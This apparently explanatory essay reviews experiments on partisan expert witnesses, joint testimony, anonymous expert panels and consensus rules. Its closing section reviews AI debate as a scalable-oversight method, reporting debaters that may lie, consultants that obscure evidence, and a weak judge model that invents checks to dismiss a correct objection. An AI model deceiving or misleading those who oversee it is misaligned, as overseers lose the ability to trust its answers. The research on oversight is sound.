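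The researchers sorted the participants by whether their existing attitudes favoured the prosecution or the defence, then randomly assigned everyone to one of three roles. Adversarial experts worked for one side in the ordinary way. Concurrent experts also worked for one side, but they wrote a joint report before testifying. Court-appointed experts worked for neither side. Everyone was supposed to rate the defendant's responsibility after reading the evidence, again after writing a report, and again after testifying in a mock courtroom.

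Under both procedures, prosecution experts rated the defendant as far more responsible than defence experts did, and the gap did not shrink after experts wrote a joint report and testified together. Perillo and colleagues had expected the adversarial experts to become more partisan as the case went on and the concurrent experts less so, but neither happened. The experts' reports did not differ between the two procedures, and their testimony differed only slightly.

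The gap between the two sides had an effect size, d, of 1.87. This is the difference between two groups' average ratings, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people within a group typically vary:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation

For example, averages of 7 and 4 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.6, would give a d of about 1.9. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 1.87 means there is about a 91% chance that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would rate the defendant as more responsible than a randomly chosen defence expert would. If the sides did not differ, the chance would be 50%. The study was small, but even the low end of the 95% confidence interval for d (1.06 to 2.67) corresponds to a 77% chance, and the high end corresponds to 97%.

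The persistent gap between the prosecution and defence experts is better evidence that the concurrent procedure did not work than the near-zero difference between the concurrent and adversarial experts (d = 0.04). That difference compares the average rating under each procedure, with both sides pooled. If writing a joint report had made the prosecution experts more lenient and the defence experts harsher by the same amount, d would still have been about zero, even though the procedure had worked.

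That evidence is weakened by the number of people who dropped out. Of the 93 participants who read the evidence, 52 finished a report and 48 testified. If the losses were even, that left 16 people in each role, with eight leaning toward each side. With groups this small, comparing the final ratings would fail more than half the time to detect a procedure that halved the gap. The repeated ratings help somewhat, because the researchers could see whether the same person's opinion changed. Given these results, a joint report is unlikely to remove partisanship but might reduce it moderately. The dropouts may also have differed from those who stayed, for instance if people who disliked working with an opponent left the concurrent group.

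The ratings did not change over time, so the gap was already there once the experts had read the file. This weakens the case for Queensland's rule that experts meet before they write their own reports.

### Selected experts and hired experts

The experts who worked for the prosecution in this study already favoured it, so the gap of 1.87 combines experts' earlier leanings with the effect of being hired. Murrie and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, isolated the effect of hiring by assigning sides at random. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, reports that the experts in that experiment thought the case was real, and that the side they believed they were working for shifted their scores on standard risk-assessment tools by a d of up to 0.85. The two studies' tasks differ too much to subtract one number from the other. Perillo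 and colleagues' design is closer to real litigation, in which lawyers look for a sympathetic expert to hire.

Some experts also choose which side they work for. Neal surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in American jurisdictions with the death penalty. Eighteen would accept death-penalty cases from the defence but not from the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for anyone. None would do the reverse. Most respondents (140) would work for either side or the court, so self-selection probably explains only part of the partisanship that judges see.

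Margaret Kovera, one of Perillo's co-authors, ran the study with a grant from the National Science Foundation. Her final report to the foundation, reproduced on Grantome, says that earlier leanings did not affect the ratings of the court-appointed experts, who were not working for either side. This is further evidence that Edmond underrated the pressure on experts, though a real effect could easily go undetected in a group of about 16 people. The result also supports remedies that remove the expert's sense of having a side, such as court appointment or hiding from experts who is paying them.

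Judges also hope that concurrent testimony will stop lawyers from hiring extreme experts who would embarrass themselves beside a colleague. Another study under the grant tested this by giving lawyers the résumés of six experts who varied in expertise and bias. The lawyers rated highly biased experts as the most desirable, whether the trial would use ordinary or concurrent testimony. But when they had to choose, 56% hired the well-qualified expert with little bias, and the type of testimony did not affect their choices.

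### What jurors learned from joint testimony

Even if experts stay partisan, they might be easier to assess side by side. Krauss, Gongola and colleagues (2018), in *Mental state at time of offense in the hot tub*, tested this on 150 people called for jury service. The main question in the case was whether the defendant had been insane. The researchers varied whether the opposing experts testified in the traditional way or together, talking directly to each other, and whether the parties or the court had appointed them.

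Joint testimony did not improve the jurors' understanding of the evidence or change their verdicts, but it made experts who favoured the defence seem more credible. The jurors' existing attitudes to the insanity defence significantly affected how well they understood the testimony, what they thought of each expert, and how they voted.

The verdict result is not very precise. If half of the jurors saw each format, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 15 percentage points. The defence expert's rise in credibility is more worrying, because jurors understood the testimony no better. Perhaps he seemed more respectable when the prosecution's expert talked to him as a colleague. This may have corrected an unfair prejudice against defence experts or created a new one in their favour, depending on whether the expert deserved to be believed.

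Kovera's grant also paid for a juror study, with a more encouraging result. People eligible for jury service watched a one-hour re-enactment of a robbery trial in which the defendant claimed insanity. The researchers varied the type of testimony, the strength of the evidence for insanity, which expert had the better credentials, and whether the experts used jargon. With ordinary testimony, jurors tended to side with the better-credentialed expert whether the evidence was strong or weak. With concurrent testimony, credentials made no difference, and jurors still responded to the strength of the evidence.

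If this holds up, it is the best experimental evidence that joint testimony helps a lay judge. It also offers some reassurance about the dominance effect, although an expert with modest credentials can still win by being more fluent. The researchers varied four things, so they could have tested 15 effects and interactions, and one might have looked impressive by chance. But they had named reliance on credentials in their grant proposal as something the study would test, which makes a fluke less likely. The bigger problem is that the final report gives neither the number of jurors nor the size of the effect. Kovera (2025) lists the juror study in her CV only as a 2014 conference poster, although the study of experts from the same grant appeared in a journal.

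Simply having two experts can also do harm. As described earlier, Kovera's laboratory found that an opposing expert makes jurors more sceptical in general but no better at spotting bad research. *The effectiveness of opposing expert witnesses for educating jurors* (Levett and Kovera, 2008) reports the experiment, which used a written transcript of a criminal trial. The defence expert's research was either sound or flawed. The prosecution had no expert, an expert who gave standard opposing testimony, or one who addressed the defence expert's methods. Jurors convicted more often when the prosecution had an expert, regardless of whether the defence expert's research was sound or whether the prosecution's expert discussed it.

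When conflicting experts make jurors sceptical of expert testimony in general, it hurts the side that needs its expert more, which in this trial was the defendant. A joint session could worsen the problem by making the disagreement more visible, or reduce it by showing jurors how much the experts agree on. Levett and Kovera's experiment cannot show which would happen, because their experts testified in the ordinary way.

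Jurors judge research better when someone explains exactly what is wrong with it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* (2023), Kovera describes a later experiment in which the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors the flaws in a study and why they undermined its conclusions. This did help jurors tell good research from bad. Cross-examination informed by science also helped jurors notice a missing control group, but not an unreliable psychological test. In *Individual versus group decision making*, Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) found that individual mock jurors sided more often with the expert who had the stronger research when cross-examination exposed flaws in the weaker research than when it dealt only with matters such as credentials.

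Lawyers may not be able to provide these explanations without help. When Kovera and colleagues showed lawyers a planned expert's research, 95% said they would try to keep the testimony out of the trial, regardless of the research's quality. Their plans for cross-examination rarely mentioned the flaws. This is a reason to let the opposing expert speak directly, as concurrent evidence does. But that helps only if the expert explains the flaw in a way that outsiders can follow. In Rares's pharmaceutical case, the experts drew molecules on a whiteboard, which is similar to Kovera's visual demonstration.

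### American judges who have used it

Adam Butt, a Sydney barrister who wants American courts to adopt the procedure, interviewed six federal trial judges about it. He reports in *Concurrent Expert Evidence in U.S. Toxic Harms Cases and Civil Cases* (2017) that all six were keen to use or try it, though three opposed letting experts confer without lawyers. American judges who use the procedure mostly bring the experts together in court but skip the joint report. Colorado's water courts do the opposite.

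Judge Jack Zouhary of Ohio used a joint session to help him decide whether buyers of polyurethane foam could sue as a group in an antitrust case. The lawyers wanted a full hearing, but he preferred to question the four economists himself. He thought he had invented the method and only later learned that Australian courts commonly used it. About a week before the hearing, he sent the parties his questions. In his *Preliminary Comments by Court Prior to Class Certification Hearing* (2014), he noted that the defendants had filed another 240 pages at almost the same time. At the hearing he moderated a discussion among the economists and let the lawyers join in on legal points. The lawyers did not cross-examine the experts, because they had already questioned them under oath. Zouhary wrote that "there is no hiding" with this method, and he found it much more effective to hear the experts together.

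Judge Douglas Woodlock of Massachusetts learned of the procedure from Justice Heerey in Australia. He brings the experts together only after the lawyers have fully examined them, and then questions them himself. He sometimes gives the experts little notice so that they cannot over-rehearse. In 2003 he and two other judges questioned two political scientists this way in a case about whether the state's electoral districts discriminated against minority voters. One of the other judges, Bruce Selya, called the session "very helpful". The judges had already heard the same experts in the ordinary way, which makes this a better comparison than one with an imagined trial. But the session may have helped only because it was a second hearing, since almost any second hearing will clarify something.

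Judge Jack Weinstein of New York used the procedure before a jury in a malpractice case about a stillbirth. When the two experts answered his questions together, it became clear that the plaintiff's expert was describing an older method of delivery and the doctor was describing a current one. Jurors can understand that difference without medical training. The jury found the doctor not liable, though nobody can know what it would have decided after ordinary testimony.

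Weinstein intervenes less when there is a jury, because jurors may give a judge's questions too much weight. Zouhary would also hesitate to question experts in front of jurors, though he thinks a joint session could help them with complicated evidence. Woodlock had used the procedure only without a jury, and would want to be very comfortable with the experts before trying it in front of jurors. Judge Robert Jones of Oregon would not use it in jury trials at all. The procedure is therefore weaker with a jury, because the people who do not understand the evidence have little control over the questions.

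American judges still occasionally use joint sessions. The law firm Carlton Fields, in *Rough Waters in the Expert "Hot Tub"*, calls such sessions rare but thinks they can "make or break a case". In one case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *In re Google Play Consumer Antitrust Litigation* (2023), the consumers' economist, Hal Singer, debated Google's economist before the court decided whether consumers could sue as a class. The court accepted Singer's evidence and allowed the class, but later excluded him as an expert. The rulings concerned different stages of the lawsuit, so they need not conflict, but the joint session did not settle whether Singer's analysis was good enough.

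### Why the judges may be right about some cases

The six English judges who rated joint testimony for the Civil Justice Council all thought it had helped them decide, and the American judges who used it were similarly pleased. One explanation for both the judges' approval and the experimental results is that the procedure is good at clearing up misunderstandings but bad at changing partisan opinions. Perillo and colleagues gave every expert the same evidence and the same question, so their experts had much less chance to discover that they were answering different questions, as in Rares's case about the family home, or describing different methods, as in Weinstein's. Whether a mentally ill man is responsible for a robbery is also partly a matter of judgment, and two experts can understand each other perfectly and still disagree.

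The judges also had a more active role than the mock jurors. A judge like Zouhary can read the reports beforehand, interrupt an expert he cannot follow, and ask the other expert whether the answer is right. A juror watching a recorded trial has to rely on the questions other people asked. This could explain why judges feel they understand more while Krauss and colleagues' jurors did not. But preparation does not guarantee that a judge will notice bad science. Kovera reports a 2019 experiment in which judges were as likely to admit testimony based on an unreliable intelligence test as on a reliable one.

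Real experts may behave better than simulated ones, because they have reputations to protect and may meet the same colleague again. Justice Pepper told Butt that concurrent evidence would not work as well in Australia without the experts' code of conduct, which has no real American equivalent. But a code can more easily restrain an expert who knows he is exaggerating than one who sincerely reads the file in his client's favour.

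The judges may have approved of joint testimony because sitting together made the experts more polite without making them less partisan, and the judges mistook politeness for impartiality. Perillo and colleagues' participants wrote a joint report and still disagreed about as much as they had at the start. A judge who saw only their final testimony would not have known that their opinions had barely changed.

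## The RAND experiment: anonymous written exchange between experts

Perillo and colleagues found that opposing experts still disagreed after writing a joint report. They couldn't tell which expert was right, because the question was whether a fictional bank robber was sane, and it had no answer to check against. In *The Potential of Blind Collaborative Justice*, Wong, Aharoni and colleagues (2015) used a question with one correct answer. They also replaced the face-to-face meeting with an anonymous exchange of written reasons, so that nobody could defer to a senior colleague. They did the study at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, with money from the US Department of Justice.

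### A theft case with a calculable answer

In the hypothetical case, somebody had stolen secrets from a company's building, and facial recognition software had identified the defendant as having used the stairwell. Participants learned that about 10% of the people in the building had used the stairwell at the time. The software correctly identified 99% of those people but wrongly identified 11% of everyone else as having used it. The question was how likely it was that the defendant had used the stairwell.

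Many people answer 99% or something close to it. But suppose that 1,000 people were in the building. Of the 100 who used the stairwell, the software identifies 99. Of the 900 who did not, it wrongly identifies 11%, which is also 99. So it identifies 198 people, and only half of them were there. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

P(stairwell, given a match) = (0.10 × 0.99) ÷ (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.11) = 0.099 ÷ 0.198 = 50%

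People who answer 99% forget how few people used the stairwell. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect, and experts make it too. In a 1978 study that Wong and colleagues cite, only 18% of a group of Harvard doctors and medical students solved a similar problem about a medical test.

### Twelve scientists exchange reasons without names

The researchers first gave the problem to 12 RAND employees with doctorates in fields such as statistics, economics and clinical psychology. They used a version of the Delphi method, which RAND had developed in 1949 to forecast how technology would affect war. Each panelist wrote an answer and an explanation alone. A coordinator then sent everyone the average answer, the most common answer and all the explanations, right and wrong, without names. The panelists answered again, and anyone who disagreed with the majority had to say why. If they still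 disagreed, they would hold a moderated discussion and answer a third time.

The panel did not need the third round, because all 12 members answered 50% in the second. Ten had already given that answer in the first round, and the other two had misapplied statistics. The first-round responses convinced one of those two, while the other came up with a valid argument without referring to anyone else's. So the exchange demonstrably changed one person's mind. That person had also seen that most of the panel had answered 50%, so they may have been persuaded by the majority rather than the reasoning.

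This procedure still has two advantages over an expert conference. Panelists who do not know who wrote an explanation cannot defer to its author's seniority, though they can still defer to a majority. The first answers are also kept, so a judge could see who changed position and what reasons they gave. Those first answers are the more valuable evidence, because agreement among ten people who have not yet seen each other's work is much harder to dismiss than agreement among twelve who have.

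In a lawsuit with one expert on each side, however, each would know who had written the other document. A court that wanted anonymity would need a panel. Wong and colleagues say that four rounds of electronic exchange can take as little as two or three hours, but somebody would still have to recruit and pay the panelists. Wong and colleagues also had no comparison group that met in person, so their exercise can't show whether anonymity works better than a meeting.

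### What 580 professionals did with the panel's answer

The researchers then put the same problem to members of nine professional societies, mostly in the sciences, and received 580 usable responses. More than half the participants had served as expert witnesses. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups: those told that the prosecution had hired them, those told that the defence had hired them, and those not told who had hired them. About half the participants saw the panel's answer before giving their own. The rest answered first, then saw the panel's answer and could change theirs.

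Of those who answered without the panel's help, 88% were wrong. About 30% gave an answer between 85% and 100%, as base-rate neglect would predict. The most common answer was 10%, the share of people who used the stairwell, which some participants may have thought the question was asking for.

Participants with an advanced science degree were more confident than the others but no more accurate. Participants who had worked as expert witnesses were on average almost 6 percentage points further from the right answer than those who had not. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so testifying did not necessarily make them less accurate, but a court that chose an expert from this group for their experience as a witness would, on average, have chosen a less accurate one.

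The table shows the average error in each group, where a person's error is the distance between their answer and the correct 50%. The largest possible error is 50 points.

| Hiring side | Before seeing the panel's answer | Same people, after seeing it | Other people, who saw it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 32.6 | 27.6 | 28.3 |
| Not told | 33.6 | 26.4 | 28.9 |
| Prosecution | 34.8 | 29.2 | 33.3 |

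People who saw the panel's answer before giving their own were about 3.5 points more accurate than those who answered without it (d ≈ 0.2). People who revised their answers improved by about 6 points. Both gains are small, given that participants had just learned that 12 scientists unanimously answered 50%. We would expect an improvement of about 6 points if fewer than one in five people accepted the panel's answer and the rest ignored it.

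One possible reason is that participants saw the panel's answer but not its reasoning. Many of them could probably have followed the calculation with 1,000 people and checked it themselves. The experiment therefore tested whether professionals defer to a conclusion given without the reasoning, which was the part of the exchange most likely to persuade them.

The 3.5-point difference also depends on who is included. In a second analysis, the researchers removed 98 people who had answered 10% and shown no sign of understanding the question. The difference between the groups then disappeared (p = 0.92), while the improvement among people who revised their answers remained. The original difference could still be real, because seeing "50 percent" may have stopped people from answering 10%, in which case removing everyone who made that mistake would also remove part of the benefit. Judging by the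 sample sizes behind the statistics, roughly 90 of the 98 came from the group that had not seen the panel's answer. The before-and-after comparison is better evidence, although inviting people to change their answers right after showing them the panel's is a fairly strong hint to do so.

### Hiding the hiring side

Some participants did not know who had hired them because the study was also testing a remedy for adversarial allegiance. In *Blind Expertise*, Robertson (2010) had proposed that a neutral intermediary choose a litigant's expert, who would review the case before learning which side requested the review. A litigant who dislikes the opinion can keep it private. According to the Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts*, either side can start the process without telling the court or its opponent.

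Wong and colleagues found no clear advantage from blinding. The blinded participants were about as accurate as those working for the defence. They were 2.8 points more accurate than those working for the prosecution, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

This is weak evidence against blinding, because the researchers measured only how far each answer was from 50%, not in which direction. A prosecution expert who answered 90% and a defence expert who answered 10% would both have an error of 40 points, so the measure could miss the partisanship that blinding is meant to prevent. People told in an online survey that the prosecution has hired them also have little reason to feel loyal to it. Murrie and colleagues' experts thought the case was real, and they did favour the side that had hired them.

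Jurors seem to find blinded experts more persuasive. In *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, Robertson and Yokum showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged malpractice trial. According to Wong and colleagues' summary, either side was more likely to win when its expert was blinded. This gives litigants a reason to use blinded experts, but also a reason to abuse the procedure. A litigant could commission several blind reviews and show the jury only the favourable one, like Jessel's solicitor with his 68 experts, except that the chosen expert would now look impartial. Robertson's original proposal included a conditional disclosure rule to address this.

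### If the panel had been wrong

The researchers knew that the panel's answer was correct before they showed it to anyone, so anyone who moved towards it became more accurate. If the 12 scientists had wrongly agreed on 90%, people equally willing to follow them would have moved away from correct answers. The experiment shows that receiving a right answer from a credible source helps somewhat. To show that consensus helps, the researchers would have had to give panels many questions, pass on their wrong answers as well as their right ones, and see whether people became more accurate overall. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether participants had recognised the correct answer or yielded to social pressure.

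The stairwell problem also has a solution that anyone who follows the argument can verify, unlike most disputes between experts in court. Wong and colleagues themselves give insanity as an example of a question on which experts may legitimately disagree. A panel might agree on such a question because its members had the same training or because the minority got tired of explaining its view, and a judge would see the same unanimous answer either way.

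Anonymous exchange is therefore most promising for the parts of a dispute that are essentially calculations, such as what a DNA match implies about a suspect. A judge could send those parts to a panel and hear the opposing experts on the rest.

### Asking what a field believes

Some legal scholars want courts to rely on consensus much more broadly. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert* (1993), American federal judges have had to assess whether an expert's reasoning is reliable before a jury may hear it. *The Consensus Rule* (Cheng, 2022) argues that neither judges nor jurors are competent to make such judgments. Cheng would have courts ask whether the scientific community believes that a drug causes a disease, instead of asking whether it does.

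This would address a problem that joint testimony doesn't solve. Two experts can write an excellent joint report without revealing that 95% of their field agrees with one of them.

Caudill, Collins and Evans (2024), in *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise*, support the idea but think jurors would be no better at choosing between experts who disagree about the consensus than between experts who disagree about the science. Under their proposal, the judge would decide at a pretrial hearing whether a consensus exists. Witnesses would describe what the field believes instead of giving their own opinions, and could include sociologists who had studied it. The judge could also consider systematic reviews, statements by professional bodies, or a joint statement by researchers on opposite sides. If the judge found a consensus, the jury would have to follow it.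 If not, the court would go back to *Daubert*.

Caudill and colleagues expect judges to get better at this with practice, because they hear many experts over a career. They cite Jaakko Taipale's study of eleven verdicts on brain injuries in Helsinki. The judges could not assess the medicine, so they relied on what the experts said about one another's claims and standing in the field. But those judges repeatedly heard the same experts on the same subject, which most American trial judges do not. Taipale also warned that the view that seemed dominant in court did not necessarily reflect medical consensus outside it. Caudill and colleagues concede that their assumptions about judges still need testing.

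The main objection is that the experts would argue about the consensus instead. They could dispute which community counts. Fingerprint examiners, for example, agree that their method is reliable, while academic critics agree that nobody has established this. They could also dispute what the community agrees on, since scientists who accept that a drug and a disease are correlated may not accept that one causes the other. The RAND study illustrates the problem. A judge who consulted the panel would have heard a unanimous 50%, while one who surveyed the professional societies would have found no consensus, with 10% the most common answer.

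Nathan Schachtman, a lawyer who opposes Cheng's rule, asks what would happen if a consensus rested on a clinical trial with suspect data. Caudill and colleagues reply that the parties must be free to challenge it. That is sensible, but a judge who must rule on whether the data are suspect is again assessing the science.

Whether a court admits expert testimony can depend on which expert communities must accept it, as the dispute over shaken baby syndrome shows. Doctors use this diagnosis to infer from a child's symptoms that somebody violently shook the child. Caudill and colleagues treat it as an easy case. They think a judge would recognise the controversy as manufactured and tell the jury to accept the diagnosis. But in *State v. Darryl Nieves* (2025), the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled 6–1 that such testimony was not reliable enough for two criminal trials, as WTOP's *NJ high court rules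 shaken baby syndrome testimony unreliable and inadmissible* (2025) reports. The court recognised that many doctors accepted the diagnosis, but held that the prosecution also needed general acceptance among specialists in biomechanics, the study of physical forces on the body, which it did not have.

Under Caudill and colleagues' proposal, a consensus in one relevant field would normally be enough, so the jury might have had to accept the diagnosis that the New Jersey court excluded. Relying on one field can let a profession certify its own methods, which is a form of expert capture, but requiring every relevant field to agree can let experts in a neighbouring field veto a sound method that they do not use.

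## AI debate: opposing models before a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. Two models take turns making short statements about a question, then a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner. The method rests on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

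The judge does not need to follow the whole argument if the debaters can narrow it to one point. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes a large change to a program while a second model reviews it. The reviewer objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step, the reviewer disputes a step that calls a software library, and the first model cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. A human judge can quickly look up the version without understanding the rest of the program.

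Most experiments use a simpler design, in which researchers take a question with one right and one wrong answer and assign each answer to a debater. The debaters, often two copies of the same model, argue for a few rounds under a word limit, sometimes quoting a text or citing sources, and the judge then picks an answer. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer, normally the wrong one half the time. In another version of debate, one model writes its own solution and a second model criticises it.

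Experts who testify jointly give their own opinions and can change them, and the code of conduct in New South Wales requires them to try to agree, whereas a debater has to keep defending its assigned answer. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines debate as a procedure in which neither side can switch answers, unlike procedures that let models revise their answers after hearing each other. The judge therefore hears an objection to every answer, right or wrong, so an objection alone is not evidence of a mistake.

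Debaters may also mislead the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's team at Google DeepMind trains models by debate. Their paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares the critic to "a highly motivated defense attorney" and accepts that it may lie. After training, the team keeps only the first model's answers and discards the critic, so the critic's honesty matters to them only as far as it affects what the first model learns. But a court has to decide the case in front of it, and a witness who lies can lead it to the wrong decision.

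### Results up to 2024

Debate first worked well on questions about long texts that the debating models could read but the judge could not. In experiments by Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), human judges of these debates reached up to 88% accuracy. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can read the text too. Some of the benefit therefore came from the debaters finding the relevant passages rather than from their arguments about them.

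In another 2024 study, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weak model judges on subjects including mathematics, coding and logic. When the debaters had no hidden information to reveal, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Consultancy is also easy to beat. A judge who believed every consultant would be right only half the time, because the researchers make half of the consultants argue for the wrong answer. A consultant can also keep the judge away from evidence that an opposing debater would have every reason to point out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which human consultants caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

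### Human judges

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on people who already had strong opinions. The 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, assessed whether specific claims about the disease were true. Experts had already checked each claim against the scientific literature. The debaters and consultants were all OpenAI's GPT-4o, with access to relevant sources. Judges answered before and after three rounds in which they could ask questions.

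Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancy sessions. The difference was largest for judges with mainstream views, who were 71% accurate after debate but only 56% after consultancy. For the sceptics, debate's lead was only 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

Much of this lead comes from sessions where the consultant argued for a wrong answer. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that judges ended up right about 84% of the time when the consultant was right, but only 37% of the time when it was wrong. Judges who started with the right answer abandoned it in about half of the sessions with a wrong consultant. On these figures, judges would have done at least as well with a consultant as with debate if the consultant had been right more than about 70% of the time. Debate is therefore more useful for protecting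 against a bad adviser than for improving on a good one, though an overseer may not know which kind a model is.

Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a judge gave and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower is better. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%, and 0.231 after debate, which is only slightly better.

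Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). They wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Across five experiments they recruited 507 people, about half of whom started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. For example, someone who believed that supersonic aircraft had never existed might have to choose between two statements about American policy towards them in the 1970s. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, debated each other, each with three turns of up to 100 words.

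Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92). After consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.25% (41 of 80) to 48.75% (39 of 80). The improvement after debate is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.028). But the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and chance could easily explain the gap between the two groups' final scores. A final accuracy of 57.6% is also not very reassuring, since guessing would give 50%.

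An overseer could act on such judges' confident verdicts and send the rest to somebody better qualified. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, people who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. An overseer could also have several people vote independently and give more weight to the more confident, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. However, Rahman and colleagues found that judges were most overconfident when they were more than 80% sure, so an overseer would have to measure how reliable confident verdicts are on each new kind of question.

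### Model judges

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to AI judges. The table shows accuracy before and after debate for several models that had no instructions about what to believe, with the human judges for comparison.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Change unlikely to be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
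| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The paper's title is a little too strong, since debate did help GPT-5.2. Every model in the table except the small Gemma also finished well ahead of the humans, although the researchers had deliberately recruited many people with mistaken beliefs. A model is still the better choice of judge for these questions. The models had probably learned most of the facts in training, so a debate could add little, but the debater on the wrong side could still talk them out of a correct answer.

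The researchers also instructed some judges to hold a mistaken belief, to see whether debate would correct it. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8%. But the researchers had told the judges both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Some judges may have just been following the first instruction, so the result is weak evidence that debate can't correct a model's real mistakes.

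Rahman and colleagues' results for model judges look better. Without special instructions, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after debate, close to the human judges' 70.1%. When it imitated the human participants' backgrounds and beliefs, and the debaters knew about this, its accuracy was 78.5%. They take this to suggest that such judges could supervise the most advanced models. But GPT-4o was judging debates between copies of itself, so it was no weaker than the debaters. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, provided a better test. Its accuracy was 70.7% after debate, 19 points higher than after consultancy.

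These results must depend on what a judge does with an argument, not just on the size of the gap between judge and debater. Gemma was far weaker than the debaters and got much worse, while the humans presumably knew even less than Gemma about these subjects and got better.

### Checking an objection or taking it on trust

Elasky and colleagues studied this directly, using tasks on which the judge could see everything. A strong model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In debate, a second copy of the strong model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. In consultancy, the judge heard only the first model, which defended its own solution rather than an assigned one. This makes the comparison fairer than one in which researchers force the consultant to defend a wrong answer half the time.

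The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 70% of the solutions were correct, a judge that accepted all of them would have 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 41%. They also read a sample of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge did its own checking: consultancy | Judge did its own checking: debate |
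|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped three of the five pairs, mostly because judges stopped accepting wrong solutions. The larger Qwen pair's gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. In the three pairs that debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge kept checking solutions itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once there was a critic.

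In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a case of each kind. One programming problem asked for a tree, a branching structure of n points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given number s. The solution rejected s only if s was smaller than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tested the examples that came with the problem and accepted the solution. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave n = 3, s = 3 as a case in which the program would fail, because it would accept s = 3 when the total must be at least 5. The judge checked this itself and rejected the solution.

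In the other case, a program worked for every n from 1 upwards but failed at n = 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge wrote out a table of checks in which the program handled n = 0 as a special case, though the code did no such thing. The judge then confidently dismissed the correct objection, which it could have confirmed by reading a few lines of code.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. When the researchers removed the later rebuttals, judges in the three successful pairs reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. This makes sense for a program, because one failing input is enough to reject it, whatever is argued afterwards. A longer exchange can also make judges less accurate. Jiang and colleagues tested weak judges on 620 difficult exam questions about which two strong models disagreed. The judges were right 57.0% of the time when they read the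 two models' arguments separately, but only 49.2% after a five-turn debate. Always siding with the better model in each pair would have made them right about 65% of the time.

There are two reasons to be careful with Elasky and colleagues' explanation. First, there were only five pairs, and the two conditions held or failed together in each, so we can't tell which matters more. Second, in the successful pairs, judges who saw the critic's opening ended up within three points of the critic's score, so a judge who just copied the critic's verdict would have done about as well. The critic was free to agree with a correct solution, which made its objections informative in a way that an assigned debater's are not. The judge's checking is most useful when the critic may be bluffing, but these critics were neither told to bluff nor rewarded for it.

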